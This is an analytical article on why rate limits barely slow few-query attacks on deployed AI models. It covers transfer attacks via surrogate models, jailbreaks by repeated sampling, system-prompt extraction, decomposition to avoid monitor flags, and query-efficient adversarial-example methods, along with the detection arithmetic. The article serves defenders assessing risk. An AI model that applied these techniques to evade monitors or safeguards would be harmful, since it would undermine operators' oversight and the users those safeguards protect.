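# Residual risks of rate limiting: attacks that need few queries to a deployed model

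## What a rate limit does and how much delay it buys

A rate limit caps how many requests a service accepts in a given period. Website operators use rate limits to keep servers from overloading and to slow down password guessing. Companies that offer AI models over the internet also use them to slow the many attacks on a model that work by trial and error. But some attacks need only twenty queries to the target model, or one, or none, and a rate limit hardly slows them. Such attacks account for much of a rate limit's residual risk, which is the risk that remains once a safeguard is in place.

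A deployed model is one that its operator has put into service for others to use, such as a chatbot, a filter that screens uploaded pictures, or a language model that other companies' software reaches through an interface (API). Outsiders usually have black-box access, which means they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the model's parameters, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour. A query is one input together with the answer it returns. For language models, it is also called a request or a call.

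MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by a US non-profit research organisation, describes levels of access ranging from full knowledge of a model's internals to access only to the physical place where its data comes from. In one case study, researchers attacked a Kaspersky malware scanner that extracted features from files on the user's own machine and sent them to a detector in the cloud. They had only black-box access to the detector, but they could take the feature extractor apart. They used the scanner to label a collection of files, trained their own model on the labels, and used that model to search for files that would evade detection. A ​private stand-in of this kind is called a surrogate model, and an attack prepared on a surrogate and then used on the target is a transfer attack. Only the labelling and the final tests went through Kaspersky's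 product. The search ran offline, where no rate limit applies, and MITRE says that this kind of offline preparation is difficult for defenders to mitigate.

### Whom the limit counts, and how

An operator can limit queries per actor or in total. *Input threats*, a chapter of the AI security guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), recommends both. A per-actor limit applies to a user account, an API key or a session. If none of these identifies the actor reliably, the operator has to use an approximation, such as an internet address or a device fingerprint. A total limit caps queries from all actors together, to guard against attackers who split their work among many accounts.

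A common way to enforce either limit is the token bucket, which holds at most C tokens and refills at a steady r tokens a minute. (These tokens are counters, unrelated to the chunks of text that language models process.) Each request uses one token, and the service refuses requests when the bucket is empty. A client that has been idle can therefore send up to C requests at once, but after that it is limited to r a minute. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Rate limits*, confirms that its API works this way, with capacity that refills continuously instead of resetting at fixed times. It adds that a limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one a second, which corresponds to a very small C.

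### What the control is for

According to the August 2026 version of OWASP's guidance, rate limiting is meant to prevent the exhaustion of computing resources and to severely slow the experimentation behind many attacks. This experimentation includes searching for inputs that fool a classifier and for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give an answer it was trained or configured to refuse. It also includes trials of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads, and the model follows them against its operator's or user's wishes. OWASP also lists attempts to recover training data and to copy a model by harvesting its answers on a large scale and training another model on them, which is called distillation. A rate limit makes all of these take more effort, time and money, and gives the defender time to notice.

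Some systems have a natural limit. A hospital scanner that produces one image per patient gives an attacker few chances to experiment, regardless of what its software allows. Other systems can hardly be limited at all. OWASP's examples are emergency dispatch, real-time fraud detection, and security monitoring that must examine all traffic. The calculations below are of little use for these systems because the operator cannot choose a small r.

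According to OWASP, rate limiting does not affect low-frequency or single-try attacks, such as prompt injection, and attackers may get around it through parallel access, several instances of the model, or a transfer attack. MITRE lists a corresponding mitigation, *Restrict Number of AI Model Queries*.

The term "low-frequency" covers two kinds of attack that defenders should distinguish. A few-query attack needs so few queries in total that it never reaches the rate limit. A slow attack may need thousands, but the attacker spreads them over weeks or across accounts so that each account stays under the limit. A defender with good linkage (the ability to tell that several queries come from the same actor) may be able to find a slow attack in the logs, because it leaves thousands of records. An attack of twenty queries leaves only twenty records, which may look like ordinary use.

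An attacker's query budget is the total number of queries they can make, at any speed, before someone stops them or they give up. Researchers can report attack success rate at budget B (ASR@B), the share of attack goals achieved within B queries to the target. A rate limit reduces harm only where ASR@B rises with B over the range the limit controls. Suppose an attack achieves 30% of its goals within 20 queries and 90% within 10,000. Limiting attackers to 20 queries then prevents two thirds of the successes. If the figures are 85% and 90%, the same limit prevents almost none. OWASP's rough estimates of the queries needed range from zero for transfer attacks to thousands for attempts to fool an unknown classifier, so we should expect both patterns.

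### Calculating the delay

OWASP advises defenders to estimate how many queries an attack requires and to work out the delay that follows. For an attack that needs N queries, from an attacker with k accounts, each allowed r queries a minute, the delay in minutes is

T = N / (k × r).

| Queries needed (N) | Accounts (k) | Queries a minute per account (r) | Delay (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 167 hours |
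| 10,000 | 1 | 50 | 3.3 hours |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 1.7 hours |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 20 minutes |
| 20 | 1 | 50 | 24 seconds |

The 167 hours in the top row, about a week, is OWASP's example. OWASP suggests that a delay this long may bring the residual risk below what an organisation will accept, especially if detection is running at the same time. The other rows show how easily the delay shrinks. A limit of 50 queries a minute, which a busy legitimate customer might well need, cuts it to a few hours, and an attacker with a hundred accounts can cut it further.

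To delay a 20-query attack by the same 167 hours, the operator would have to allow only one query every 500 minutes, or about three a day, and few services could keep their users under that limit.

The formula is an approximation, and four refinements matter in practice.

If each account's bucket holds C queries and starts full, the attacker can send the first kC queries immediately. The delay is then (N − kC) / (k × r), or zero when N is no larger than kC. A limit that permits bursts of 20 therefore doesn't delay a 20-query attack. A bucket that holds one query shortens the delay only slightly, so 20 queries at one a minute take 19 minutes instead of 20.

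A daily or monthly cap can delay an attack more than a per-minute limit. In July 2025, the free tier of Google's Gemini API allowed 5 requests a minute and 100 a day to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. At 5 a minute, 10,000 queries would take 33 hours, but the daily cap stretched that to 100 days on one account. The cap would not have slowed a 20-query attack, which would still have taken four minutes. Daily and monthly caps therefore work well against attacks that need many queries, and they inconvenience ordinary users less than a harsh per-minute limit because people use services in bursts.

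A total limit across all accounts takes k out of the calculation, but it also lets attackers block other users. Suppose a service's legitimate users send 2,000 queries a minute at the busiest time, and the total limit is 2,200. However many accounts the attackers hold, they can then send only about 200 queries a minute without crowding out legitimate users, so 10,000 queries take at least 50 minutes. At night, legitimate users send far fewer queries, so the attackers can send many more. Attackers who are willing to crowd out legitimate users can use up the limit and shut everyone else out of the service.

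Finally, N can fall as attack methods improve. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) reports that an early method for fooling image classifiers under black-box access required more than 100,000 queries, and that later methods cut the number by one to three orders of magnitude. At one query a minute, 100,000 queries take 69 days, but a thousandfold cut reduces that to an hour and 40 minutes. A defender who calculates T from a published N should use the lowest credible figure and expect it to fall.

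### Limits that large providers publish

The large providers of language models allow several thousand queries a minute rather than one. Anthropic listed three sets of standard limits for Claude Opus 5.5 at the start of December 2026, and OpenAI's developer documentation for its flagship model, *GPT-6 Astra*, also listed three in late October 2026. The table shows these limits and how long 10,000 queries would take if the limit on requests per minute were the only constraint.

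| Provider and model | Requests a minute, lowest to highest of the three tiers | Time for 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4,000; 10,000; 13,000 | 2.5 minutes; 1 minute; 46 seconds |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 5,000; 10,000; 15,000 | 2 minutes; 1 minute; 40 seconds |

Twenty queries take less than a second in every case, not counting the time the model needs to answer.

Users usually reach other limits before the request limit. Both companies also cap the number of tokens per minute. If each query has 1,000 tokens in the question and 500 in the answer, Anthropic's lowest set of limits, which allows 400,000 output tokens a minute, permits 800 queries a minute, so 10,000 queries take 12.5 minutes. OpenAI's lowest tier allows a million tokens a minute, counting both questions and answers. That permits roughly 667 queries a minute, so 10,000 take 15 minutes. These delays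 are five to eight times longer than the request limits alone would impose, but still very short.

Cost may be the tighter constraint. At GPT-6 Astra's list price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same query costs 3.5 cents, so 10,000 queries cost $350 and 20 cost 70 cents. Anthropic caps monthly spending at $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its Start, Build and Scale tiers. A monthly cap works as a query budget because waiting a few minutes does not restore it. As of July 2026, Google showed the request limits for its Gemini models only to signed-in customers, but it published spending limits, and customers in the lowest paid tier could spend $10 in any ten minutes. At one cent per query, that allows 1,000 queries per ten minutes, so a 10,000-query attack takes about an hour and a half. A 20-query attack costs 20 cents, so the limit does not delay it.

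Anthropic may start organisations without a history in an Evaluation tier, with limits below the standard figures, as part of its measures against fraud and abuse. It also applies ramp limits, which restrict how fast a customer's use can grow from one minute to the next. Both make it harder to open an account and use it at full speed on the same day, but an attacker who needs only 20 queries doesn't need full speed.

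Published limits also change quickly, mostly upwards in recent examples, so a risk assessment that relies on a provider's limit should be dated. In early September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed a limit of 500 requests a minute for the lowest paid tier. By late October, the company had rearranged its tiers, and the lowest allowed 5,000. Customers could enter the lowest paid tier for $5, according to a late September version of OpenAI's *Rate limits*. A year earlier, Willison (2025), in *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*, noted a similar increase for GPT-5, from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute in the lowest tier.

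Providers are not negligent in setting limits this high. OpenAI says it sets its limits to protect against abuse, keep access fair, and control the load on its machines. Its example of abuse is a malicious actor who floods the service with requests. Limits chosen for these purposes have to be well above a large customer's peak use, so they cannot also delay an experimenter for a week.

OpenAI counts requests per organisation and per project, Google per project and Anthropic per organisation. If a company runs a tutoring app on one of these APIs, all its pupils share the company's limit, and a single pupil trying out jailbreaks may use only a tiny part of it. The company therefore has to set any limit per person itself. OpenAI recommends that developers give each user a daily, weekly or monthly limit, with a hard cap or manual review for those who exceed it. OWASP adds that when only the deployer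 can practically apply a limit, the provider and deployer should put their division of duties in writing.

Limits for people who use a finished product can be far tighter. OpenAI's ChatGPT Business plan includes 15 messages a month to GPT-6 Pro, which runs on GPT-6 Astra, in its Standard version (an allowance shared with one older model), and 50 a week in its Premium version. A 20-query attack would exceed the Standard cap and have to wait for the following month, unless the attacker has a second account, but it would fit within a week on Premium. Whether an attack counts as few-query thus depends on the cap as well as on the attack. However, the underlying model is also sold through the API at 5,000 requests a minute, and an attacker who only wants an answer from that model will probably use the API. A defender should do the calculation for every route to a model and assess the risk on the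 fastest.

### Time for detection

Delay alone seldom defeats an attacker, because a patient one can wait a week. It helps mostly by giving the defender time to respond. During that week, a filter can flag a query, an analyst can review the account, and the company can close the account before the attack is complete.

An attacker's chance of escaping detection depends heavily on N, the number of queries the attack needs. If a monitor flags each query with probability p, independently of the others, the attacker escapes all flags with probability (1 − p)^N. With a rather weak monitor, where p = 0.001, an attack of 10,000 queries raises ten flags on average and has about a 0.00005 probability of raising none. An attack of 20 queries has a 0.98 probability of raising none.

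To have an even chance of flagging a 20-query attack at least once, the monitor must flag each harmful query with probability 0.034, some 34 times the original rate. The probability must be 0.14 for a 95% chance, and 0.39 to match the near-certainty of the 10,000-query case. Other things unchanged, a monitor that flags harmful queries this often will also flag more innocent ones. Acting on those flags causes false blocks, in which a safeguard refuses a legitimate query. On a service with millions of queries a day, even a small rate of false blocks will annoy a great many users.

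Flags also have to arrive early enough for the defender to act. On average the first one comes after 1/p queries, or 1,000 in this example. At one query a minute, that is almost 17 hours into a 167-hour attack, which leaves the defender about 150 hours to respond. At 5,000 queries a minute, the first flag comes after 12 seconds and the attack ends within two minutes, so an analyst can't step in and only an automatic suspension would help. By slowing the attack, a rate limit makes the monitor's flags more useful. OWASP similarly notes that investigation and other follow-up measures can limit the damage when an attack unfolds over time, whereas a fast attack calls for immediate automatic responses.

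Few-query attacks remove almost all of this benefit. In the example above, 98 out of 100 such attackers are never flagged, and the other two have on average finished half their work by the time they are. OWASP sensibly recommends logging every breach of the rate limit and, where warranted, treating it as a possible incident. This is the simplest alarm, but few-query attackers don't trigger it because they stay below the limit.

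The independence assumption is questionable. Queries in a trial-and-error attack tend to be near-copies of one another, so a monitor that misses one will often miss others for the same reason. Suppose one attacker in twenty has found a style of query that the monitor never flags. Then the overall chance of escaping detection over 10,000 queries is at least 0.05, about a thousand times higher than the formula gave. Similarity can also help the defender. A stateless monitor evaluates each query alone, but a stateful monitor evaluates it together with earlier queries and can therefore detect a long run of near-copies. To do this, it needs enough queries and a way to link those sent from different accounts. If 100 unlinked accounts send 100 queries each, nine or ten accounts are flagged and the other ninety can continue.

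### When flagged queries are the tighter budget

So far this section has treated all queries alike, but on many platforms an attacker can send a great number of ordinary queries and only a handful that break the rules. Salmani and colleagues give the example of the social network X, where an account can publish up to 2,400 posts a day but is suspended after roughly 5 to 10 violations of the content rules. Suppose an attacker wants to get forbidden images past X's automatic detector and tests altered versions by posting them. If the detector flags half of them and X suspends the account after ten violations, the attacker gets only about 20 posts, far below the daily limit.

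With the usual methods, the detector can realistically catch about half of the attacker's queries. The attacker sees only whether an image passes, and wants the passing version closest to the original. The standard procedure is to start with one image that passes and one that does not, test the point midway between them, keep the half of the interval in which the verdict changes, and repeat. If the change is equally likely to lie anywhere in the interval, the detector has an even chance of catching each test image.

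Salmani and colleagues express the attacker's problem as a total cost,

total cost = (flagged queries) × c + (unflagged queries) × 1,

in which c is the price of a flagged query measured in unflagged ones. Older attack methods in effect set c to 1. The X example allows an estimate of the real price. An account is good for 2,400 unflagged posts in a day or for 10 flagged ones, so a flagged post costs about 240 times as much, and 480 times if the platform suspends after five.

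An attacker who knows this can rearrange the search by testing points much nearer to the image that already passes, instead of the midpoint, so that most tests pass as well. This takes more queries in total, but fewer of them are flagged. In extreme cases, the extra queries become a burden themselves. Earlier "stealthy" methods, which gave unflagged queries no weight, could make around a million of them for every 100 flagged. At ten violations per account, 100 flags use up 10 accounts. At 2,400 posts a day, a million posts use up roughly 400 accounts if the attacker opens a new one whenever the daily allowance runs out, or take well over a year on a single account. Salmani and colleagues designed their method to balance the two kinds of query, and in some settings it lowered their weighted total by up to 40% compared with existing attacks.

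A limit on violations and a limit on volume complement each other. The violation limit stops a careless attacker within 20 posts. An attacker who avoids it has to send more unflagged queries, and the ordinary rate limit then slows them down. Which limit the attacker reaches first depends on the share of queries that are flagged. If an account is allowed V violations and a share f of its queries is flagged, it lasts for about V/f queries. With ten violations and 2,400 posts a day, the account runs out of violations within the first day if f is above roughly 0.4%. Below that, it reaches the daily cap first. Attackers therefore have good reason to lower f. One way is a decomposition attack, which splits a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless and combines the answers elsewhere.

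X's numbers are only an illustration. Nobody has measured how consistently the platform enforces them, and a language model provider may react to a first serious violation or to none. The same reasoning applies to any service that suspends accounts after repeated violations, but the suspension can come too late to stop an attack that needs few queries. An attack that succeeds on its third query has collected at most two violations by then, well short of the five to ten that would have closed the account.

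## Why an attack may need only a few queries

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it from yes/no answers. A good question halves the remaining possibilities, so twenty good questions can pick out one thing among about a million. Many attacks on deployed models obey the same arithmetic. The attacker lacks a piece of information, such as which small change to a picture will get it past a filter, and each answer supplies part of it. The number of queries the attacker needs is at least

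(missing information) / (information per answer).

An attack needs few queries if the attacker has little left to learn or if each answer reveals a lot. It can also need few if the attacker doesn't need to learn anything and only has to try something that often works.

### The Fano bound

Information theory measures both quantities in bits. One bit is what a yes/no answer conveys when both answers were equally likely beforehand. The exact form of the rule rests on an inequality that Robert Fano derived at MIT in the early 1950s. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, describe it as the oldest information-theoretic tool for showing that no method can succeed with too few observations, and arguably still the most versatile. For an attacker who sends queries, it gives

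N ≥ (H(T) − h(e) − e × log2(K − 1)) / C.

- N is the number of queries.
- T is the unknown that the attacker wants to identify, and K is the number of candidates for it.
- H(T), the entropy of T, is the attacker's uncertainty about T before the first query, in bits. If all K candidates are equally likely, H(T) is log2 K. Otherwise it is smaller.
- e is the probability of a wrong conclusion that the attacker will tolerate.
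- h(e) is the binary entropy of e, the uncertainty about a yes/no event that happens with probability e. It equals −e × log2 e − (1 − e) × log2(1 − e), which is 0 when e is 0 and 1 when e is one half.
- C is the most information about T that one answer can carry, in bits. An answer with m possible values carries at most log2 m.

The two subtracted terms are the uncertainty that an attacker who tolerates some errors can leave unresolved. The term h(e) covers uncertainty about whether the final guess is right. The other term covers the share e of cases where the guess is wrong and the truth could be any of the other K − 1 candidates, which leaves at most log2(K − 1) bits unresolved in those cases. The answers must supply the rest of H(T), at no more than C bits each.

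If the attacker tolerates no error and all candidates are equally likely, the bound reduces to log2 K divided by C.

| Candidates left (K) | Missing information | Information per answer (C) | Minimum queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 (2^20) | 20 bits | 1 bit (yes/no) | 20 |
| 1,048,576 (2^20) | 20 bits | 5 bits (32 possible answers) | 4 |
| 8 | 3 bits | 1 bit (yes/no) | 3 |
| 1 | 0 bits | any | 0 |

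Tolerating some error changes these numbers only a little. With a million candidates and yes/no answers, an attacker who accepts a 1% error rate still needs 19.7 bits, and therefore 20 queries. At a 10% error rate, the Fano bound falls to 18 queries. The bound is a minimum, and even the best method may need more. In this case, 18 yes/no answers can separate only about a quarter of a million candidates, so the attacker would be right about 25% of the time instead of 90%.

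Scarlett and Cevher give a version of the bound that also covers attackers who choose each query based on earlier answers. It requires each answer to depend only on the current query, the unknown and fresh randomness. For a chatbot that remembers a conversation, the whole conversation so far therefore counts as the query. C must be the most information that an answer could carry at any stage of the attack, because the attacker's knowledge changes along the way.

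How close an attacker can get to the minimum depends on what each query can test. The midpoint search that Salmani and colleagues describe for image filters gains about one bit per query, because both verdicts are equally likely. If an attacker can test only one candidate at a time and there are a million candidates, the answer is almost always "no", and a query gains about 0.00002 bits on average. Finding the right candidate this way takes an average of about half a million queries.

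### Three routes to few queries

An attacker can raise C by getting more informative answers. A numerical score from a filter reveals more than "allowed" or "blocked", and a language model may return hundreds of words. But only information about T counts, and a fifty-word refusal may convey no more than "no". Some models also show the reasoning text they produce before the answer, and some APIs return logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token. Unless the operator withholds them, an attacker can use either to judge how close a failed attempt came to succeeding.

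More prior knowledge lowers H(T). The attacker may have studied a surrogate model or may know of attacks that other people have found. Even uncertain knowledge helps. Suppose an attack developed on a surrogate has a 0.9 probability of being the one that works on the target, and the other million or so candidates share the remaining 0.1 equally. H(T) is then about 2.5 bits instead of 20. If the attacker accepts a 10% risk of failure, the bound is zero. This is what happens in a transfer attack, where all the learning took place on the surrogate. A published working attack puts later attackers in a similar position, at least until the operator changes the model.

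A high chance of success per try makes learning unnecessary. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all B tries fail with probability (1 − p)^B. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^B.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time. An attacker can exploit this by repeating the request, without understanding why any particular try worked. If each try succeeds independently with probability p = 0.05, the chance of at least one success in B = 20 tries is 1 − (1 − p)^B, or about 0.64.

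| Success probability per try (p) | Success within 20 tries | Success within 1,000 tries | Tries for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 693 |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | almost 1 | 69 |
| 0.05 | 0.64 | almost 1 | 14 |
| 0.3 | 0.999 | almost 1 | 2 |

Limiting an attacker to 20 tries instead of 1,000 prevents 97% of the successes when p, the chance that a single try succeeds, is 0.001, but only about a third when p is 0.05, and practically none when p is 0.3. Reducing p tenfold may protect a model more than tightening the limit tenfold, because a lower p also helps against attackers who need only one or two tries.

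The formula overestimates the attacker's success if the tries are not independent. An average p of 0.05 could mean that one attack goal in twenty always succeeds and the other nineteen never do. Twenty tries per goal would then achieve only 5% of the goals, not 64%. Real systems probably lie somewhere between this case and full independence, so a defender can't derive ASR@B from a published single-try success rate and needs a measurement at the budget in question.

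### How much richer answers help against language models

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measured how the number of queries an attack needs falls as a language model's answers reveal more. They tested seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. The attacks tried to jailbreak the model, extract its system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions), or recover articles that the researchers had made it forget. A jailbreak counted as successful if a safety classifier flagged the answer as harmful, whether or not the answer would have helped anyone do harm. The other two types of attack succeeded only if they closely reproduced the system prompt or the forgotten article.

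An attack took about a thousand queries when the attacker could see only the answer, about a hundred with logits, and a few dozen with the full reasoning. At one query a minute, a thousand queries take about 17 hours, while a few dozen take perhaps half an hour. The experimenters stopped every attack at 2,000 queries, which cut the slowest runs short, so the true figure for answers alone may well be higher than a thousand. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the counts for current ones could be quite different.

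More generally, Kaneko and Baldwin found that attacks that adapt each query to earlier answers need fewer queries when each answer reveals more. They estimated how many bits each answer revealed about the attack's success and plotted this against the number of queries, with both axes logarithmic. A slope of −1 means that doubling the information halves the queries. For two adaptive methods, the slopes were between −0.97 and −1.03 for all seven models. A third method, which simply reworded the request until something worked, needed far more queries. Its slopes were between −0.32 and 0.26, so richer answers made little consistent difference, as the theory predicts for an attacker who ignores the answers and relies on repeated tries.

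### A scaling law, not a guaranteed minimum

Kaneko and Baldwin also state a theorem, according to which an attacker who tolerates error e needs at least

log2(1/e) / I

queries, where I is the information per answer in bits. A defender might want to use this as a safety margin and set a query cap just below it. Unfortunately the theorem is wrong as printed, and a very simple case is enough to show it. Suppose the unknown is a yes/no fact, both possibilities are equally likely, and the target always answers truthfully. One query settles the matter with no error at all. I is 1 bit, so at an error of 1% the printed formula gives log2(100) = 6.6, or seven queries. At 0.1% it gives ten.

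The mistake is in the last steps of the proof. By Fano's inequality, N × I must be at least H(T) minus the uncertainty that the tolerated errors leave behind. The proof shows that this leftover uncertainty is smaller than log2(1/e), then concludes that N × I is at least log2(1/e), even though the leftover uncertainty should be subtracted from H(T). For a yes/no fact, H(T) is at most one bit, so Fano's inequality never requires more than one bit in total, however small the error. The version that Kaneko and Baldwin presented at NeurIPS 2025 has the same theorem and proof. *How many queries does it take to break an AI?*, an article from the researchers' university, MBZUAI, also presents the formula as the minimum an attacker needs.

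The error matters most for jailbreaks, where the unknown is whether the attack succeeds. When an attacker must identify a hidden text exactly, the formula can be valid for a different reason. If the text has more than about 110 equally likely values, the full Fano bound at 1% error is higher than the printed bound, so the printed bound is true but weaker than it could be.

The formula makes more sense when answers are noisy. Suppose the target's answer to the yes/no question is correct only 60% of the time, independently on each repetition. Each answer gives the attacker about 0.029 bits of information. The attacker can repeat the question until one answer has come up 12 more times than the other. This procedure reaches the wrong conclusion less than 1% of the time.

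| Queries to settle a yes/no fact at 1% error | Answers always right | Answers right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Fano bound | 1 | 32 |
| Kaneko and Baldwin's printed bound | 7 | 229 |
| Number that suffices | 1 | 59 on average |

Even here, an attacker using a standard sequential test needs only about a quarter of the supposed minimum. Kaneko and Baldwin use the same kind of test to argue that an attacker can come close to their bound. An attacker who has to fix the number of queries in advance and decide by majority needs about 130. *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints* (2025) gives explicit constants for that case, which put the smallest possible number between 48 and 192.

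The formula still has the right form for weak, noisy signals. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, explain that if two possibilities are equally likely, the number of observations needed grows in proportion to log(1/e) divided by a measure of how differently the observations behave in the two cases. For weak signals, that measure is within a constant factor of I. This scaling holds only if the signal is weak enough, which rules out the noiseless case. It also fails when one possibility is initially much more likely than the other and the attacker wants only a modest improvement on guessing. Pensia and colleagues add that applying Fano's inequality directly can give too low a number when the tolerated error is small, as with the 32 in the table.

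A defender can therefore use the measured law for comparisons. For example, if a change to the service halves the information in each answer, an adaptive attacker will probably need about twice as many queries. The defender can't use the law to support a claim such as "no attacker can succeed in fewer than 200 queries". The law also doesn't apply to attackers who don't need to infer anything because their first request happens to work.

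### When a query cap provably helps

Valid lower bounds on the number of queries do exist for evasion, in which an attacker makes small changes to inputs so that a classifier gets them wrong. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) consider an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows the task and the training method, but not the particular training examples. The attacker sends yes/no queries and must then produce a rule for altering inputs. The rule succeeds if it causes at least half as many errors as an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier could cause. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries that lets some attacker succeed with 99% probability.

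Their main theorem has a simple idea behind it. Let s be the highest probability with which any single rule, fixed before the first query, would succeed. After B yes/no answers, the attacker has seen one of at most 2^B possible sequences, and can have prepared one rule for each. The overall chance of success is therefore at most 2^B × s. To succeed with probability 1 − e, the attacker needs

B ≥ log2((1 − e) / s).

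If s is one in a million, an attacker who wants 99% success needs at least 20 queries, and a cap of 10 queries keeps the chance of success at or below about 0.001. If s is 0.05, the theorem guarantees only that the attacker needs at least five queries for 99% success. The probability s rises when the attacker knows more, and it plays the same role here as prior knowledge does in the Fano bound.

The number of queries an attack needs depends strongly on the type of classifier. Głuch and Urbanke studied artificial tasks with m training examples and d-dimensional data.

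| Classifier | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, data on two parallel line segments | at least proportional to m |
| Quadratic neural network, data on two concentric spheres | at least proportional to d, probably at most d² |
| Straight-line boundary, data on two parallel line segments | a constant, whatever m is |
| Any deterministic training method, when the attacker knows the training examples | 0 |

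A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. Its boundary has a separate shape in each region, so learning the boundary in one region helps an attacker little elsewhere. A straight-line boundary has no such local detail, so the attacker can find two points on it by repeated halving and draw the line through them. Ten queries locate each point to within about a thousandth of the search range, so twenty are enough for the whole boundary. The last row is zero because the attacker can train an identical copy and study it privately. The result for quadratic networks is less certain than the others because the proof covers a simplified model of the network's errors, and its extension to the real errors is a conjecture.

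High accuracy also gives only a little protection. For a broad class of training methods, Głuch and Urbanke prove a lower bound on the number of queries an attack needs, and this bound grows with the logarithm of accuracy. They cite a quadratic network trained on a million examples in 500 dimensions, with an estimated error rate of about 10^−20. An attacker with full knowledge of this network could still cause errors on half of all inputs. Even if the network meets the theorem's conditions in the most favourable way, the theorem guarantees only that an attack needs about 64 queries.

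Adding randomness to a classifier can also raise the number of queries an attack needs, while at most doubling the classifier's ordinary error rate. However, the guarantee weakens as the data gains dimensions. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 dimensions. At that size, ignoring a constant factor, a guarantee of 100 queries covers only alterations smaller than about 1/39,000 of the distance between the classes, which is too small to be of practical use.

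So a query cap provably helps if it is lower than the query complexity and several other conditions hold. It has to limit the attacker's total queries over all accounts and all time, not only the query rate. The training examples and any added randomness must stay secret, and the attacker must not have a good surrogate. The attacker must also want widespread errors, because Głuch and Urbanke's definition doesn't cover someone who wants to get one particular picture past a filter, which may take far fewer queries. These conditions are hard to meet, and nobody has calculated a comparable bound for a commercial image filter.

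For jailbreaks, a similar counting argument gives a stronger guarantee in one special case. Suppose the model returns the same refusal after every failed try, and no single request has more than probability s of succeeding, given what the attacker knows at the start. The attacker learns only that each try failed, so any plan amounts to a fixed list of requests, and the chance of success within B tries is at most B × s. If s is one in a million, a cap of 1,000 tries keeps the attacker's chance at or below 0.001. If s is 0.05, a cap of 20 guarantees nothing, because the bound reaches 1. If a published jailbreak usually works, no cap above zero will help much. The guarantee also weakens quickly when refusals differ in informative ways. If a failed try can produce 32 distinguishable answers, the upper bound on the attacker's chance can grow up to 32-fold with each further query.

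## How many queries it takes to fool a classifier

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a classifier mislabels it, although a person would still recognise it. For instance, adding a faint pattern to a photo of a cat may lead an image classifier to label it "dog". An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one and is usually much harder. The two are the same for a filter that answers only "allowed" or "blocked", because each input has only one wrong label.

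### Searching with scores

Many classifiers return a confidence score with each label, such as 0.92 for "cat". An attacker who sees scores can make a small change, check whether the score for the correct label falls, and keep the changes that help. A more systematic version estimates a slope. If x is the picture, u is a random pattern of small pixel changes and s is a small step, two queries give

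slope along u ≈ (score at x + s × u − score at x − s × u) / (2 × s).

Averaging over many patterns gives an estimate of the gradient, the combination of pixel changes that alters the score fastest. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so measuring the slope for each number separately would take about 300,000 queries per step. Practical attacks use a rough estimate from far fewer patterns.

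An attack can succeed even when the classifier's scores are hard to interpret. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked Google Cloud Vision, which returned a varying number of labels with scores that seemed to be neither probabilities nor logits. They started from a photo of a dog and changed it until it looked like a picture of skiers, while the service still labelled it "dog".

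Square Attack (2020) changes random square patches of the picture, without estimating slopes, and keeps each change that brings the classifier closer to an error. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), it was run on 100 tiny pictures from a standard test set and needed an average of 63 queries against an ordinary classifier and 72 against one trained to resist such attacks. An attacker with full access to the model needed 7 and 21, respectively. These averages may make the attacks look more effective than they are. In another test in the paper, Square Attack lowered the resistant classifier's accuracy only from 82.6% to 81.3%, so it failed on nearly every picture. The two results are hard to reconcile unless repeated rounds let the attack change a picture by more than the stated limit.

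### Searching with labels alone

If the service returns only a label, a small change to the input usually leaves the label the same, so the attacker learns something only near the decision boundary, where the label switches. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack for this case. It starts with a picture that the classifier already gets wrong and takes random steps along the boundary towards the original picture, discarding any step that restores the correct label. The final alterations were about as small as those of attacks that compute gradients from the model's parameters. But many of the steps are wasted, and each answer gives the attacker at most one bit of information.

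*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) made the steps less random. The attack first finds a point on the boundary by binary search. It tests small random changes around that point and uses the labels to estimate which way the boundary faces. It then steps in a promising direction, returns to the boundary and repeats. According to *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of such attacks, HopSkipJump had higher success rates than the Boundary Attack and found smaller alterations.

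Finding the exact boundary in every direction takes many queries. *ADBA* (2024) avoids most of them by testing two directions at the same distance from the original picture. If only one changes the label, that direction is better, and the attack can move on without finding the exact boundary in either.

### How far the counts have fallen

Salmani and colleagues report that an early black-box method needed more than 100,000 queries. By 2019, according to a survey cited in *Distributed Black-box Attack* (Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström, 2022), attackers who could see the classifier's scores had success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. Progress since then has been slower and has varied by classifier.

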